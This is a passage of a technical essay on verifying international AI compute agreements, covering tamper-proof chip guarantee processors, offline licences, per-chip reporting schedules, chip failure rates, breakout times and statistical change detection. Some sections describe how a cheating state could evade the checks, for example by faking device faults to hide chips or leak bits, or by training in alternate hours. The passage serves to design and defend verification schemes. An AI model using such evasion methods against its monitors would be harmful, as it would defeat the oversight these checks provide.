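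The choice of hash is harder to settle. The two fastest methods use a secret key, and they make a reliable record only while the Prover doesn't have it. But the Prover would need the key to recalculate every hash, which it must be able to do to check the Verifier's processor. BLAKE3, the keyless method in the live tests, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest SHA-3, another keyless method, on reconfigurable chips called FPGAs. They calculate that 12 copies of the circuit would handle about 410 gigabits a second and take up roughly 13% of a chip costing about $4,000. Amodo Design has left FPGA tests for later.

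Larger trials have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The startup Lucid Computing is running another testbed, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. Neither project is described as a test of the complete gateway. Work on wardens may be lagging, since *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo has graded that work "not on track".

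A simpler approach is further along in hardware testing. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments that capped the bandwidth between small groups of AI chips. The cap affected training and inference differently enough to support using it to block one while allowing the other. The cap requires no record of the traffic, so there are no hashes from which a Verifier could learn about the workload. But it would not show what the site had computed or, by itself, remove signals from the timing of the traffic it let through.

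## A reporting scheme for 100,000 chips, with its costs

Equipment at the edge of a site can record or limit traffic, but the Verifier can't use it to find out what each chip has done. Other proposals put the check inside or beside every chip. Two of them supply most of the parts for a complete reporting scheme: a processor that tests a chip's work against agreed rules, and a digital licence that the chip needs to keep running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five reports on the use of computing power, and three such licences.

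### A processor that checks the rules

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small open-source processor. All the chip's data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could block anything that broke the rules. The rules could change if enough of the parties signed an update. The proposal is usually called flexHEG, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls its main component the guarantee processor. This processor could do all its checking on the device and sign a certificate that the chip had followed a rule, so the workload data would never leave the device.

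A cap on training compute is awkward to check this way, because one run may use 100,000 chips while each guarantee processor monitors only its own. Petrie and Aarne propose that every processor keep a list of running totals, one for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. A chip that sends data to another sends its list first. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and, for chips on both lists, keeps the higher total.

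Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would send back 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time and get 5,000. A list with a separate count for each chip has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000. At about 28 bytes per chip, a list covering 100,000 chips is 2.8 megabytes, and it stays inside the site. Each processor can then report whether the whole run is still below the cap.

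Some parts of the design would reveal timing. Before a job starts, the guarantee processors exchange encryption keys so that their chips can communicate. In one version, each processor first requests permission from an outside authority, which would reveal every new job and its size. A Prover would want the other version, in which the processors look up the keys in a table stored on site and send nothing out.

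Petrie and colleagues also rule out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review. Scheduled reports are compatible with that rule if the owner can read each one before it is sent. Petrie and Aarne suggest something close to constant-rate reporting as a defence against tampering. Each chip would frequently send an "all OK" signal, and someone would investigate any chip whose signal didn't arrive on time.

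Proponents of flexHEG hoped to see it deployed by 2027, and the projects in their roadmap add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed flexHEG claims, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development.

### Why the renewal date matters

Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down once it has used up an allowance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a signed licence that states the allowance, a meter that counts the chip's use, and a mechanism that restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" because the authorities could halt AI development by refusing to renew licences.

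The example licence in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, allows one chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. When they run out, the chip checks for another stored licence and, if it has none, stops and requests more. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, the allowance lasts 6.8 days. An idle chip with its clock slowed to a fifth of that speed would take 34 days to use it up.

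Renewing licences on demand in this way reveals when chips are in use. Suppose 60,000 of a site's 100,000 chips start a training run at 09:00 on 1 March with one fresh licence each. Early on 8 March, the site sends 60,000 requests almost at once, and it does so again every 6.8 days until the run ends. Anyone counting the requests can tell how many chips are in the run and work out when it started. Smaller licences would give a more detailed record, because a busy chip with a licence for 10<sup>13</sup> cycles would request a new one every 98 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which have both benefits and drawbacks for governance.

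Restarting a chip can also trigger a request. A later design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip can do nothing until it receives new approval.

Now suppose that every licence runs from Monday to Monday, however much the chip computes. All 100,000 chips renew each Monday, and the requests reveal only how many chips the site has registered. A week of non-stop work takes about 1.03 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, almost the same as the allowance in the 2024 example, so the fixed date need not reduce the Prover's computing time. It also prevents operators from hoarding unused cycles for later, because a weekly licence expires whether or not the chip is used. Petrie and Aarne mention the hoarding problem and suggest usage reports as a remedy,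 but these would reveal the workload again.

The licences would all have to be identical, since larger allowances for busy chips would show which ones were busy. A chip that restarted midweek would have to put its request in its next scheduled message. The request must not contain anything the chip can choose freely. In Petrie's main 2025 design, each security circuit sends a random 128-bit number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. With 1,000 circuits and two renewals a day, a chip would send 32 kilobytes of random-looking data daily, in which a corrupted circuit could hide secrets. Petrie also describes a version that uses the circuit's identity and a counter instead, which would suit rival states better because it leaves nothing to choose.

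### The scheme

The scheme below combines these proposals with the timing rules from earlier systems. It is an original illustration, not a published design, and nobody has tested it. The 512-byte report and the ten-minute reporting interval are assumptions. For a site with 100,000 chips, it works like this:

1. A device beside each chip covers the whole of every interval, such as 12:00 to 12:10, whether the chip is busy or idle.
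2. The device has until 12:20 to apply the rules and sign a verdict. "Pass" means that the chip did nothing forbidden in the interval.
3. The Prover's gateway checks that the report has the agreed format, encrypts it and releases it in that chip's own slot between 12:20 and 12:30. The slots are 6 milliseconds apart.
4. If a report is missing, the gateway sends unsigned filler of the same length. The Verifier discards the filler and records a gap.

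Having the Prover's gateway do the encryption gives the owner the review that Petrie and colleagues want. It also follows a suggestion by Baker and colleagues that Provers physically limit what monitoring devices can send. However, the Prover sees a failing verdict before the Verifier does and could withhold the report, though it would then have to account for the gap.

A 512-byte report has room for more than a verdict. A conventional signature takes 64 bytes and encryption about 50. The chip's identity, the interval, the software version, and the state of the clock and seal need fewer than 100 in total. That leaves almost 300 bytes, and 252 of them can hold the chip's verdicts for the past week, at two bits for each of 1,008 intervals.

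Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and these are much longer. The shortest in ML-DSA, an American standard, takes 2,420 bytes, so a report would grow to about 3,000 bytes. The extra length is manageable, but ML-DSA allows many valid signatures for the same message, so the designers would need another way to close the kind of hidden channel that Simmons found.

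### What the traffic costs

Each chip sends 144 reports a day, so the site sends

100,000 × 144 = 14.4 million reports

14.4 million × 512 bytes = 7.4 gigabytes

7.4 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 0.68 megabits a second.

Network headers would add roughly a tenth. The next table compares this scheme with heavier ones. The 100-kilobyte figure is also an assumed size, for a cryptographic proof that the device applied the rules correctly. The Verifier could check this proof without seeing the data. The last row uses Petrie and Aarne's estimate that a log of a chip's operations would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second.

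| What each chip sends | Messages a day | Data a day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes every 10 minutes | 14.4 million | 7.4 GB | 0.68 Mbit/s |
| 3,000 bytes every 10 minutes | 14.4 million | 43 GB | 4 Mbit/s |
| A 100 kB proof every 10 minutes | 14.4 million | 1.4 TB | 133 Mbit/s |
| 512 bytes every second | 8.6 billion | 4.4 TB | 410 Mbit/s |
| Its full activity log | Continuous | 86 TB | 8,000 Mbit/s |

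The basic scheme needs less bandwidth than many home internet connections provide, and a year of its reports would fit on one 3-terabyte hard drive. Even reporting every second would use only 0.4% of a 100-gigabit link. Computing is a tighter limit. With one-second intervals, the Verifier would have to check 100,000 signatures a second instead of 167, and every device would have to produce a verdict within a second or so. Proofs need little bandwidth, but producing one for ten minutes of an AI chip's work could take far more computing than the work itself.

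The choice between reporting every minute and every ten minutes therefore depends mainly on how quickly the Verifier has to detect a violation, not on bandwidth.

### Keeping 100,000 devices in step

An ordinary quartz clock drifts by around 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Without correction, it would be off by a full interval after about a year. The Verifier could send all the devices the same signed time signal in every interval, containing a random number to copy into their next report. The number would prove that the device made the report after the signal, so a Prover could not prepare passes in advance. The signal could arrive over a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, which Petrie and Aarne suggest for delivering licences to isolated sites.

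Some verdicts will be late. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A slowdown that long could make a reporting device miss seven deadlines in a row. The device would fill each missed slot with a report marked "no result yet" and add the verdict to a later report. The agreement would need a final deadline, perhaps six hours, after which a late verdict would count as missing.

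The network will also lose reports. If one in 10,000 disappears, the Verifier misses 1,440 a day. The devices don't need to resend them, because every report repeats the past week's verdicts, so the next one supplies the missing verdicts ten minutes later. If the losses are independent, the site will lose two reports in a row from the same chip about once a week.

**Updates and keys.** Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless it receives new software regularly, for example every three months. Updates should fall on fixed calendar dates, because a Prover that chose its own dates would tend to pick gaps between training runs. Restarting 1,000 devices per interval would take about 17 hours for the whole site. The devices could change their signing keys on the same day, and the old keys could remain valid for another week in case something went wrong.

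A fixed expiry date gives power to whoever approves the updates. If the parties fell out and nobody signed the next version, every chip would stop. Petrie and colleagues propose letting chips fall back permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. That protects the Prover from a shutdown, but Petrie and Aarne warn that fixing a security flaw in the fallback version would then require the users' cooperation.

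Ordinary maintenance, such as firmware and operating system upgrades, interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 at least once a day, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A reporting device with its own power and network connection could keep sending reports through most of this work. If the device shares the server's connection, the Prover has to declare the maintenance, and clusters of declarations could reveal the gaps between jobs.

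**Adding and retiring chips.** The gateway could reserve 120,000 slots and fill the spare 20,000 with dummy reports to hide new deliveries from outside observers. This would raise the traffic to only 0.82 megabits a second. The Verifier would still need a physical count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start counting chips and reading their identifiers in under a year, and that the parties could jointly monitor the entrances within two years. A retired chip should stay under seal until inspectors have seen it destroyed, because otherwise chips reported as retired could easily be sent to a secret site. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace broken chips in a fixed group as an open question.

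Both sides have to audit the reporting devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a device with two processors, one made by each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. A fault in either processor would also stop the device. Petrie and Aarne's version with three processors would accept any result that two of them agreed on. Inspectors could also take apart randomly chosen devices and compare them with the published design.

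### Forty-eight failures a day

At the rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's Llama 3 training, 100,000 chips would have

100,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 48 failures a day,

or one every half-hour. Other figures are of the same order. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report one every 18 minutes at Meta, or 80 a day. Their smaller run, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips in each server, that comes to about 29 a day for 100,000 chips.

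Not all of these training interruptions would stop a device from reporting. On the smaller run, the most common cause was faulty GPU memory, at 23%, and a separate device could keep reporting despite this. Maintenance, reboots and operating-system faults caused nearly 18%. If the devices depended on their servers, about eight of the 48 failures would each stop reports from eight chips. Network failures can stop reports from more chips at once. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from Alibaba, where 0.051% of rack switches suffer a serious error or crash each month. With 72 chips and one switch per rack, a site of 100,000 chips would lose a whole rack's reports about once every six weeks.

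The gateway's filler hides these gaps from an outside observer, but the Verifier sees which chip stopped reporting and when. If busy chips failed twice as often as idle ones, the Verifier could usually tell a working site from an idle one within a day or two by counting failures (48 a day instead of 24), even with passing verdicts.

A corrupted reporting device could also fake a fault to send the Verifier a secret. A day has 14.4 million combinations of chip and slot, so a group of corrupted devices that kept to 48 faults a day could pass about 940 bits daily through the choice of which chips failed to report and when. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening for unusual failure rates, but this would miss the channel because the failure rate would be normal.

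A cheating Prover would use a chip's silence mainly as an excuse. It could claim that the chip's device had broken, then run a forbidden job on the chip or take it away. If the Verifier wrote off every silent chip without inspecting it, the Prover could remove about 17,500 in a year. The interlock in Petrie and Aarne's design would prevent the forbidden job, because all the chip's data passes through the guarantee processor, and a chip whose processor has stopped receives no work. It would not stop a thief from removing the chip and trying to bypass the processor elsewhere.

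A Prover could rarely claim plausibly that it didn't know the cause of a failure. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the run on 32,000 GPUs, only 1% of interruptions had no known cause. The diagnostic data shows how the chips were working together, so the Prover would not want to hand it over. It could instead name a cause from an agreed list and keep the faulty part for inspection.

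### Rules for missing reports

| Rule | Effect on an honest site | What a cheater could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every silent chip is a breach | About 48 breaches a day | Very little |
| Up to 75 newly silent chips a day need no explanation | Exceeds the limit about once in 24 years | About 27 chips a day |
| The Prover gives a cause within a day | About 48 explanations a day | As much as it can explain falsely |
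| Inspectors examine ten silent chips a day, chosen at random | Ten examinations a day | Little, if repeated |
| A silent chip must stay off until it reports again | Loses about 0.05% of its computing | Nothing, if the shutdown works |

The limit of 75 assumes that chips fail independently. One failed switch could stop 72 chips from reporting and use up nearly the whole allowance, so the agreement would have to count failures with a common cause as one event. A cheater who faked 27 failures a day could also collect nearly 10,000 chips in a year without exceeding the limit on an average day.

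Random inspection greatly reduces that room. If five of a day's 48 silences are false and inspectors examine ten, they have a 71% chance of finding at least one false silence that day, and a 97.5% chance within three days. Inspectors can easily recognise that a chip is missing, but if the chip is there and works normally, it is harder to tell whether the alleged fault was real, since many real faults disappear after a reboot.

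Some proposals are stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if the Council could not verify compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the parties to power off hardware they cannot verify and to keep checking that it stays off.

This strict rule causes little disruption when applied to single chips. If repairs take a day, 48 chips are silent at any time, and most of them are broken anyway. Applying the rule to a whole site is dangerous because a cut cable would silence all 100,000 chips, so anyone who could cut the cable could shut down a country's AI. Petrie recommends licences that last for days and backup routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. The agreement could therefore stop a single chip after an hour of silence but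 a whole site only after several days. A Prover might cut its own cable to gain those days, so inspectors would need to be able to read the devices on site in the meantime.

### One report per chip, rack or site

The gateway could send each chip's report to the Verifier separately or combine the reports first. The table assumes racks of 72 chips, as in NVIDIA's NVL72, and 512-byte reports every ten minutes.

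| | Per chip | Per rack | Per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 14.4 million | 200,000 | 144 |
| Average rate | 0.68 Mbit/s | 9.5 kbit/s | 7 bit/s |
| What a failure reveals | Which chip, and when | Which rack, and when | That one more chip is silent |
| Devices a cheater must corrupt to falsify the whole record | 100,000 | About 1,400 | One |
| Chips silenced if one reporting device fails | One | 72 | 100,000 |

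Combining the reports is useful mainly for secrecy, since even the largest traffic figure is already small. If a site sends only the number of silent chips, the Verifier no longer learns which ones they are. This reduces the most information that corrupted devices could send using 48 false faults from about 940 bits a day to about 150.

A combined report has to give a count, because with 48 chips under repair the site could never send "all passed". Each rack would have a failure about every 29 days, so around 3.5% of racks would be incomplete at any time.

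Enclosing whole racks could also save time, because racks have a standard size and Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design and install than small ones. But they would prefer never to open an enclosure after sealing it. At the Llama 3 rate, a rack of 72 chips would have about 38 failures in three years. Reboots would fix some of these, and spare chips could replace others, but inspectors would probably have to open and reseal many racks. A single-chip enclosure would have about one failure every six years.

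The best arrangement is probably to keep each chip's signed reports in a sealed store at the site, which would take up 2.7 terabytes a year. A counting device would check the signatures and send the Verifier only the site's total numbers of passes, failures and silent chips. A cheater could falsify these totals by corrupting that one device, so both sides would have to inspect it, and it would need spares. Inspectors could later open the store and compare the signed reports with the totals for randomly chosen intervals. This would expose a false count without giving the Verifier a continuous record of every chip.

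## How much delay a treaty can afford before a breakout succeeds

A count of failing chips helps the Verifier only if it arrives while there is still time to act. Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach its goal once it starts prohibited work, whether it cheats in secret or openly leaves the agreement. Within that time, the Verifier has to detect the violation, check the evidence and respond. Nuclear inspectors have set deadlines on this basis for decades. For AI, breakout could take anywhere from an hour to a year, depending on the goal.

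### The nuclear inspectors' deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets targets, called timeliness goals, for how soon inspections should reveal a diversion. It bases them on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives estimates of conversion times, and its 2001 glossary lists the matching timeliness goals.

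| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals apply to the sudden removal of roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The conversion times assume that the state already has the factories, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. The IAEA (2014) explained in a report to its governing board that inspectors could not rule out that a state had the technical capability to process diverted material. A chip agreement would similarly need to assume that a cheater has its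 data and training code ready and lacks only the computing power.

The 2001 glossary says that detection time should roughly match conversion time. But a state that began with plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in ten days, and inspectors working to a one-month goal might arrive almost three weeks later. The inspectors also accept that they will miss some diversions. The 2014 report gives target detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

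A deadline does not give inspectors access, as events in Iran have shown. The IAEA stopped its inspections there when Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. At the end of July it reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities by 13 November 2026. Hourly chip reports would expose a similar refusal within hours, but the other parties would still have to decide how to respond.

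### Limits that a large site could reach in hours

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines a warning as "early" if it comes before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage in AI development. To turn this definition into a deadline, the parties have to specify how much computing gives a meaningful advantage.

The most specific proposal is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s outside monitored sites. If each H100 ran at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of them would take 18 days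 to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

A site with 100,000 such chips is far faster:

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 25,000 seconds, or 6.9 hours.

Newer chips shorten this further. NVIDIA's B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The draft treaty's cost estimates assume that training uses half of that capacity, or 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

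| Size of the run, in operations | 100,000 chips at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.9 days | 12 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 5.1 days |

These times are optimistic for the cheater. Few developers could keep 100,000 chips fully busy during an hour-long run, and a model usually needs more work after its main training. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would also gain a state little today. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> by the draft treaty's estimate. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms keep increasing what the same amount of computing can achieve. A breakout run of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the more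 realistic threat for now.

The lower threshold leaves much more time to respond. If the only rule were a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, a device that kept a running total would truthfully report a pass until the run crossed the cap. Because the draft treaty requires approval from 10<sup>22</sup>, an unapproved run on the slower chips breaks the rules after four minutes, which leaves nearly all of the 6.9 hours to respond before the run reaches the cap.

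### Estimates measured in months

Published estimates of AI breakout mostly concern a slower process, catching up with a rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it reaches the level where the leader stopped in 12 months. If it resumes after a year, catching up takes 8.6 months, and after two years it takes 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause.

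The leader keeps its lead if

D + ℓ < T<sub>catch</sub>,

where D is the detection delay, ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, and T<sub>catch</sub> is the follower's catch-up time. (If the pause is due to end before the leader can respond, the end date replaces D + ℓ.) Detection after ten months is soon enough for a dash at the start of the pause, but too late for one that begins a year later. An agreement that lasts for years may therefore need stricter deadlines as it goes on.

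Gan's inputs are illustrative, and many come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in only 4.4 months. Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan assumes. In one simulation, the leader pauses for a full 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first.

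Construction times give another estimate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a state outside an agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and has just begun to build a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one of a gigawatt or more would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before they withdraw, so that the others have time to stay ahead of the newcomer.

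The estimates in hours assume that the chips are already installed and running, so they apply to registered sites. A state that first has to build a data centre or catch up with years of a rival's research needs months. A one-day reporting delay hardly matters in that case, but it could defeat an agreement meant to stop any single run from crossing a threshold.

### The longest possible delay

Suppose that the Verifier acts only after k consecutive intervals have failed, and that an interval fails only if forbidden use fills the whole of it. The worst moment for a violation to begin is just after an interval has started. Almost a full interval T then passes without counting, and the k failing intervals take another kT. The last report waits for the hold time H, and the Verifier needs a processing time P to turn the reports into usable evidence. The longest detection delay is therefore

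(k + 1)T + H + P.

With hourly intervals and k = 2, the longest delay is three hours plus the hold time H and the processing time P. A 24-hour hold makes it 27 hours plus P, and a one-hour hold makes it four hours plus P. The scheme for 100,000 chips has ten-minute intervals and releases each report within 20 minutes of the interval's end, so its longest delay is 50 minutes. A pool mix has no maximum delay, because a report can stay in the pool indefinitely.

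The next table subtracts these delays from the breakout times, with P set to zero.

| Run | Breakout time | Left after 27 hours | Left after 4 hours | Left after 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup>, slower chips | 6.9 hours | None (20 hours late) | 2.9 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup>, slower chips | 2.9 days | 1.8 days | 2.7 days | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, slower chips | 29 days | 28 days | 29 days | 29 days |
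| 10<sup>24</sup>, B200s | 1.2 hours | None (26 hours late) | None (2.8 hours late) | 24 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup>, B200s | 12 hours | None (15 hours late) | 8.3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup>, B200s | 5.1 days | 4.0 days | 5.0 days | 5.1 days |

The time that remains has to cover both the review and the response. If analysts took two days to review an alarm, as they do to produce the reviewed bulletin in the test-ban network, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> on B200s would finish before they did. Refusing to renew a weekly licence could take up to seven days to stop a chip, which is too slow even for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> on B200s. Only an automatic block inside the site, such as the one Petrie and colleagues propose for the guarantee processor, would stop the fastest runs. The Verifier would then learn from the report that the block had been needed.

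The rule about consecutive intervals has a loophole. If an interval fails only when forbidden use fills all of it, a cheater can pause for a second in every hour and never fail. The device should therefore fail any interval that contains forbidden use, which also shortens the longest delay by one interval. Even then, the cheater could work only in alternate hours, so that no two consecutive intervals fail, and finish the 6.9-hour run in 13 hours.

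### Fourteen false alarms a day

A Verifier might still want to wait for repeated failures, because even very reliable devices make mistakes. If one verdict in a million is wrong, the site's 14.4 million daily reports contain

14,400,000 × 0.000001 = 14.4 false failures a day.

Nuclear inspectors tolerate far more false alarms per test. The 2001 glossary sets the chance of a false alarm in their material accounts at 5% or less, but inspectors run few enough tests to follow up each discrepancy. At a 5% rate, the chips would produce 720,000 false failures a day.

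Each false alarm also risks exposing some of the Prover's secrets. If inspectors opened the sealed record of every failing chip, 14 false alarms a day would let them read about 5,300 records a year, even if the Prover violated nothing. A Verifier might welcome this, and if its engineers helped design the devices, they could make them more likely to fail during interesting jobs. An agreement should restrict each inspection to the chip and interval in question, and treat an unusually high rate of false alarms at a site as a fault in the devices.

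Requiring two failures in a row before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms if errors are independent. The chance that two consecutive verdicts from one chip are both wrong is then one in a trillion, and the site would have a false alarm about once in 190 years. But real faults tend to persist. If a faulty device had a one-in-ten chance of repeating its error in the next interval, the site would still have more than one false alarm a day.

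A better rule is to allow a set number of failures across the whole site, as with the shuffled verdicts. A fast breakout needs most of the site, so thousands of chips would fail at once, whereas honest errors would produce on average one false failure every ten intervals. Five or more false failures in the same ten-minute interval would occur by chance about once in 250 years, so a Verifier could act on any interval with five or more failures without waiting for a second to confirm it. A cheater who stayed below this limit could use at most four chips, which would take 20 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the slower speed.

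Counting across chips does not protect against a shared fault. One bad software update could make thousands of honest devices fail together and look exactly like a breakout. Updating the devices in groups of 1,000 would help because the failures would follow the order of the updates.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some checks give much weaker evidence than a device that reads the chip's data. For instance, readings from a power meter outside a server hall can suggest that training is under way but can't confirm it. Spotting a change in a stream of such readings as soon as possible, while limiting false alarms, is a statistical problem called quickest change detection.

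The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score W. After each reading x<sub>n</sub>,

W<sub>n</sub> = max( 0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ln[ p<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) / p<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) ] ),

where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability of that reading during a violation and p<sub>0</sub> its probability at an honest site. Suspicious readings raise the score and reassuring ones lower it, but never below zero, so a cheater cannot build up credit through years of good behaviour. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. The average time to a false alarm is then at least e<sup>h</sup> readings, and the average delay after a violation begins is roughly

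h / D, with D = Σ<sub>x</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(x) ln[ p<sub>1</sub>(x) / p<sub>0</sub>(x) ].

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, this time measuring how much evidence an average reading provides.

Suppose a meter takes a reading every ten minutes. It flags 1% of honest readings and, because the cheater disguises the work, only 30% of readings during a forbidden run. Each flag adds ln(0.30/0.01) = 3.40 to the score, and each clear reading subtracts 0.35, so during a forbidden run the score rises by an average of D = 0.78 per reading. To keep false alarms to at most one a year, or one in 52,560 readings, the alarm threshold h must be 10.9. The average delay before detection is then about 14 readings, or 2.3 hours.

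Waiting for two flags in a row would take about as long, but would cause a false alarm every 70 days. CUSUM would also catch a cheater who tried to avoid consecutive flags by working only in every other ten-minute interval. The score would still rise on average and reach the threshold after about 7.7 hours, while the run to 10<sup>24</sup> would take nearly 14 hours.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings. With 100 such meters and still at most one false alarm a year among all of them, the delay rises from 2.3 hours to 3.3 hours.

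Recent experiments suggest that such monitors are plausible. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a passive power meter that looks for the regular rhythm of training inside a declared inference workload. Its readings go into an "anytime-valid" test, which an inspector can check after every reading without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. The test detected most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computation. On the slower chips, that would lengthen a 2.9-day run to 5.6 days. A day's delay is acceptable for a run of that length, but too long for one that finishes overnight.

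Sensors closer to the chip detect hidden work faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor on the chip's electrical supply raised the alarm a median of three seconds after the first step of a hidden training episode. The test day included only episodes that alternated with declared work, not ones that ran alongside it. If such results hold up, detection will take seconds, and most of the delay will come from release and review.

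### Private change detection

Private versions of change detection add random noise so that an alarm reveals little about any one reading. In the simplest version, the meter randomises each flag before anyone sees it, reporting the correct flag with probability e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) and the opposite flag otherwise. With ε = 1, the reported flag is correct 73% of the time. The meter then flags 27% of readings when there is no violation and 41% when there is one, so D falls from 0.78 to 0.042. The average delay rises from 2.3 hours to 43 hours.

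If both sides trust a device to see the true flags, it can keep an exact score and add noise only when it compares the score with the threshold. One reading can change the score by at most Δ = 3.40 + 0.35 = 3.75. A standard method adds Laplace noise once to the threshold, with an average size of 2Δ/ε, and fresh noise to the score at every check, with an average size of 4Δ/ε. For ε = 1, the noise at each check averages 15, which is more than the original threshold. To keep false alarms to one a year, the designers would have to raise the threshold to about 150, and the average delay would be about 25 hours.

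| Version, with at most about one false alarm a year | Average delay | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.3 hours | None |
| Noise in the comparison, ε = 1 | About 25 hours | Roughly doubles the delay |
| Noise in every flag, ε = 1 | About 43 hours | Roughly quadruples the delay |

Even these delays protect only a single ten-minute reading. A permitted run that lasts for weeks affects thousands of readings, so its protection weakens over time, as it does with DP-Sync. As with the compute cap, it is better to run the exact test inside a sealed device and send out only the result. The Prover then loses some privacy only when the threshold is crossed.

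### Three ways to speed up an alarm

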